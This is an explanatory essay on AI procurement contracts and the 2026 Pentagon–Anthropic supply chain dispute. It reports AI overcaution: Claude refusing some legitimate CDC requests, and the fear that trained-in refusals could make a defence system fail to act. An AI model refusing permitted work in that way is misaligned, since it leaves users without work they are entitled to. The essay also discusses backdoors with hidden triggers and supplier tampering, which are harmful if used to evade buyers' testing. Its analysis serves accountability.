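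In October 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from New Zealand and six other countries published joint guidance for buyers. They advise organisations to make sure that their direct suppliers, and the third parties behind them, report vulnerabilities "upon discovery". That goes well beyond the EU's duty, which applies only once somebody has exploited the weakness. But the guidance does not bind suppliers, so the buyer has to get them to agree to report.

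The agencies also advise buyers to discuss security with a supplier early, put security requirements in the contract, and set out who is responsible for what. They suggest asking, for example, how the supplier makes sure nobody has tampered with the training data or the model. They want buyers to keep a register of approved model versions and test each new version before using it.

A contract can turn this advice into obligations. The most valuable term would probably be a warranty that the supplier has planted no backdoor and has told the buyer about every serious weakness it knows of, such as ways for an outsider to take control of the system or extract the buyer's data. The warranty is limited to what the supplier knows because no supplier can honestly promise that its model has no weaknesses. The contract should define the supplier's knowledge to include the results of its own testers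 and contractors. Otherwise, a sales manager who has never seen those results could sign in good faith even if they revealed a serious weakness.

The buyer also needs notice of weaknesses that the supplier discovers later. It could ask to be told within 24 hours if attackers are already exploiting the weakness, and within a few days if the supplier found it in testing. Many suppliers must now report exploited weaknesses to the European authorities at least as quickly. The buyer should expect to keep the details confidential, because a supplier will be more willing to disclose an unrepaired weakness to a customer who cannot pass it on.

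Audit rights let the buyer check these statements. TechTarget recommends asking for summaries of security tests, the history of repairs and the supplier's disclosure policy. It also notes that suppliers will want to protect their weights and unpublished evaluations. The two sides can agree on a secure place where the buyer's experts examine the documents without copying them. Those experts should see at least some of the underlying test records, because summaries can leave out clear evidence, as they did in Anthropic's sabotage experiment.

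Finally, the supplier should announce changes to the model before making them. TechTarget also recommends the right to stay on a particular version (version pinning) and to return to an earlier one in an emergency. The contract should define a change broadly enough to include further training, compression and new filters, because each can alter the model's answers. A buyer might ask for 30 days to test an ordinary update, but should let the supplier install an urgent security fix sooner.

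A pinned version keeps its old weaknesses. The Cyber Resilience Act sometimes lets a manufacturer repair only its latest version, provided that customers can move to it for free and without paying to change their own systems. A buyer who wants to stay on an older model should therefore ask how long the supplier will keep protecting it.

Even a good contract cannot make a supplier reveal a weakness that its government has ordered it to keep secret. Small customers usually have to accept a large supplier's standard terms, but they can still ask in writing about known weaknesses before they buy. A refusal to answer is useful information, and in many countries customers have grounds for a claim if they later discover that an answer was false.

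## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

A contract can settle what a supplier must disclose and how the buyer may use the product, but only if both sides agree to its terms. In March 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, excluded Anthropic from its supply chain because the company would not drop two limits on military use of its model, Claude. Anthropic had stated both limits openly, and nobody had found a backdoor in Claude. Officials argued they could no longer trust the company not to tamper with the model. One federal court rejected the exclusion, and another upheld it under a different statute.

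### The contract talks

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms from March 2025. The order also states that Anthropic passed an 18-month vetting for Top Secret work and, in July 2025, won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

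The Pentagon already had looser terms for using Claude than commercial customers did. They allowed offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human in control. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

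Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the company's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he said that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote existing law, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He wrote that the limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The objection was not only technical, since Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values.

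The two sides exchanged draft terms by email while arguing in public. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

### Two designations and two lawsuits

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The government later conceded in court that no statute gave him the power to impose that ban.

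The formal designations, dated 3 March, relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code lets the secretary exclude suppliers from the military's national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, which the government later used against DeepSeek, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that a FASCSA designation can spread to civilian agencies after a review. No American company had publicly received either designation before.

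Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo he wrote on 2 March. He was also negotiating the contract with Amodei, and on 4 March he sent Amodei new contract language and said "I think we are very close here".

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one for each statute. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation and the wider orders on 26 March. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges thought the possible financial harm to one company mattered less than the risk of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. Lin issued her final ruling for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September the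 D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one.

### What Anthropic could do to a running model

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's limits. Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector answered in declarations to the California court.

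| | The Pentagon's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anthropic could alter Claude during an operation | After delivery, Anthropic cannot reach the model or read what users ask it |
| Shut-off | Anthropic could disable Claude | Anthropic has no means of shutting down a delivered model |
| Updates | A new version could contain a hidden change | Each update is a whole new model, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before use |
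| Refusals | Anthropic could build its own policy views into Claude | The limits on the Pentagon exist only in the contract, and Anthropic cannot enforce them technically |

The government never rebutted Anthropic's account of whether it could access Claude or shut it off. On 17 March, Michael still told the court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he filed a second declaration that discussed only updates. By the summer, government lawyers wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". Lin concluded that they had conceded the point.

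Anthropic's own staff supplied this evidence, so a careful buyer would want to check it. But the Pentagon and its contractors control the machines that run Claude Gov, and could have told the court if they had found a way for Anthropic to get access. They could also compare the hash of the running file with the hash of the file they tested. Anthropic's answer depends on the buyer controlling the machines, and would not hold for a model that runs on the supplier's own computers.

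The remaining risk was in future versions, which government lawyers said Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" alter before delivery. Lin replied that the Pentagon chose when to install a new model and tested it first, and that the government had offered no evidence that those tests were inadequate.

The judge was right about the evidence, but such tests protect a buyer less than her ruling suggests, because they would almost never hit a well-chosen trigger by chance. The Pentagon could have made this argument, but it applies to every supplier of language models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether it trusted the company.

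### Refusals that come from training

The D.C. Circuit's majority relied on a different risk, which does not require Anthropic to interfere with a running model. A developer's training before delivery affects what a model later refuses to do, and those refusals remain if the model never changes after delivery.

According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" built on Claude might "fail to engage". This seems to contradict Lin's finding that Anthropic could not enforce its limits by technical means. Both could be true if Lin was referring to a model already delivered and Katsas to the next one.

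The majority cited two incidents. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The other incident concerned an overseas military operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the government presented evidence that Anthropic had claimed the operation would break its terms of use.

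Lin's order makes both incidents look less serious. The CDC was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the military case, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude while talking to a software vendor. The record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or something else. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designations that Anthropic had no objection. Neither incident involved Claude Gov refusing a military task, though the CDC incident is good evidence that training can interfere with legitimate work.

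The Pentagon could have measured the risk of ordinary refusals, because they do not depend on a secret trigger. If it gave a new version 30,000 realistic requests and the model wrongly refused none of them, the true rate of wrong refusals would probably be below one in 10,000, since a model with that rate would have only about a 5% chance of passing the test. Even at one in 10,000, an operation that sent the model 500 requests would have about a 5% chance of at least one wrong refusal. That may be acceptable for summarising reports, but probably not for air defence. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble those in the operation, which is uncertain because wars tend to produce situations that nobody thought to test.

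### How the courts could differ

The two statutes define a supply chain risk in similar but not identical words.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA, Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
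| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |

Lin read Section 3252 as a law against covert acts and hacking. Congress passed it in 2010 because it feared the global trade in computer parts exposed military systems to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". She held that a company does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms, and she found no concrete reason to suspect that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its model.

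In the FASCSA case, Anthropic argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" showed that Congress was targeting conduct with bad motives. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority disagreed, holding that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation, in the plain sense of the word, by training it not to do certain tasks. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority defined "manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, whether the law applies depends on what a supplier does to its product, regardless of motive.

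The majority could therefore uphold one designation without defending the other. Steptoe notes that the majority did not dispute Lin's view that Section 3252 requires a bad motive, or her finding that Anthropic had none. Where FASCSA's meaning was unclear, the majority also sided with the government because national security was at stake, and it asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable.

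The majority's best argument is that Congress chose "any person", which is plainly broader than "an adversary", eight years after it passed the older law. But the majority's reading of "manipulate" makes the word "maliciously" in the definition almost pointless. The statute covers someone who "maliciously" introduces an unwanted function. If all training counts as manipulation, it also covers a developer who trains in such a function in good faith.

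Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought FASCSA also required malicious intent. In her view, Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and was not thinking of an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product. She warned that contractors would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

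### Evidence and retaliation

The courts also disagreed about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions, which the First Amendment forbids. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. Lin held that the government had made a public example of a critic. The wording of the statutes does not explain this disagreement, and the two cases rested on the same facts and record, according to a legal note on Mondaq.

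Her evidence included Hegseth's announcement, in which he accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had worked under the same two limits without calling them a security risk. Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result, although the Pentagon's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The record contained no discussion of milder measures, which Section 3252 required Hegseth to consider.

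The government's later behaviour did not suggest that it feared sabotage. Michael was still trying to reach a deal the day after the designation. From April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model that is good at finding software flaws. Lin's order cites news reports that the NSA had begun to use the model.

This evidence makes it hard to believe that officials saw Anthropic as a saboteur. It does less damage to the majority's argument about refusals. Officials could sensibly use Mythos to find software flaws and still keep Claude out of weapons because they worried it would refuse certain tasks. But that worry does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

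The courts also differed over procedure. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Lin thought advance notice would have mattered, since the company could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had not followed FASCSA's rules on advance notice, but held that following them would not have changed Hegseth's decision. It is unclear whether that is right. Explaining remote access would have made little difference if the Pentagon's concern was trained-in refusals, but the memo also relied heavily on the risk of interference during an operation.

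### Where the exclusion stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. The court had not announced a decision by then.

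Two days later Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that the company would not allow its software to be used to manage battles or develop weapons. The refusal he described is much broader than the two limits in the court record.

The exclusion is now narrower than Hegseth first announced. Lin's permanent order still blocks the Section 3252 designation and the related orders to other agencies. The FASCSA designation stands, but according to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Claude only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, and only from work on the contract concerned, not from unrelated commercial business. In October, Steptoe noted that the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database, which it must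 do to apply the exclusion broadly.

### A stated limit and a hidden weakness

The Pentagon was reasonably concerned about reliability. If an air defence system fails to fire, its operators are in the same danger whether the supplier sabotaged the model or trained it to be cautious. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief supporting the government, criticises Lin in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for giving too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Anthropic's willingness to make exceptions may have increased that uncertainty. Michael said the company had told the Pentagon in December that its officials would have to call in real time to ask for an exception, which would be impractical in a battle.

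Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer replied at the May hearing that the government could simply not buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. This does not fully answer the Pentagon, because a contractor could build Claude into a product that the military buys. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could probably deal with subcontractors, and pointed out that Michael's memo had not mentioned the problem.

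However, an openly stated restriction is different from a concealed weakness. The Pentagon knew which two uses Anthropic objected to, so it could test for refusals on those tasks, use another model for them, or end the contract. A company that planned to sabotage its customer would have done better to accept every term and say nothing. By contrast, the public learned from CrowdStrike's tests, not from DeepSeek, that R1 often refused to write code for Falun Gong.

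One of the two limits was partly a disclosure of a known weakness, because Anthropic was telling a customer that its model was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision. Buyers should want to hear about such weaknesses. If a warning like this can contribute to a designation, other suppliers have a reason to withhold theirs.

A supplier that is open about what it wants its model to refuse still cannot list everything the model will refuse. A model trained to avoid autonomous killing might also refuse a permitted request about missile defence, and neither the supplier nor the buyer would know about this weakness until somebody tried such a request.

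The same is true of practically all commercial language models, because their developers have trained them to refuse some requests. If training counts as manipulation whenever it might disrupt a government's work, FASCSA could cover any of them. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, criticizes the ruling for leaving contractors more uncertain. The Pentagon must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that milder measures would not work, but the majority did not examine those findings very strictly. A supplier's status may therefore depend more on whether it accepts the Pentagon's terms than on how its model behaves.

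A narrower test could require evidence about the model itself, such as how often the version in use refuses tasks the buyer needs done. The Pentagon was well placed to collect this evidence because it had Claude Gov on its own systems and already tested each version before using it. Lin found no discussion of those tests in the record the government compiled to justify the exclusion.
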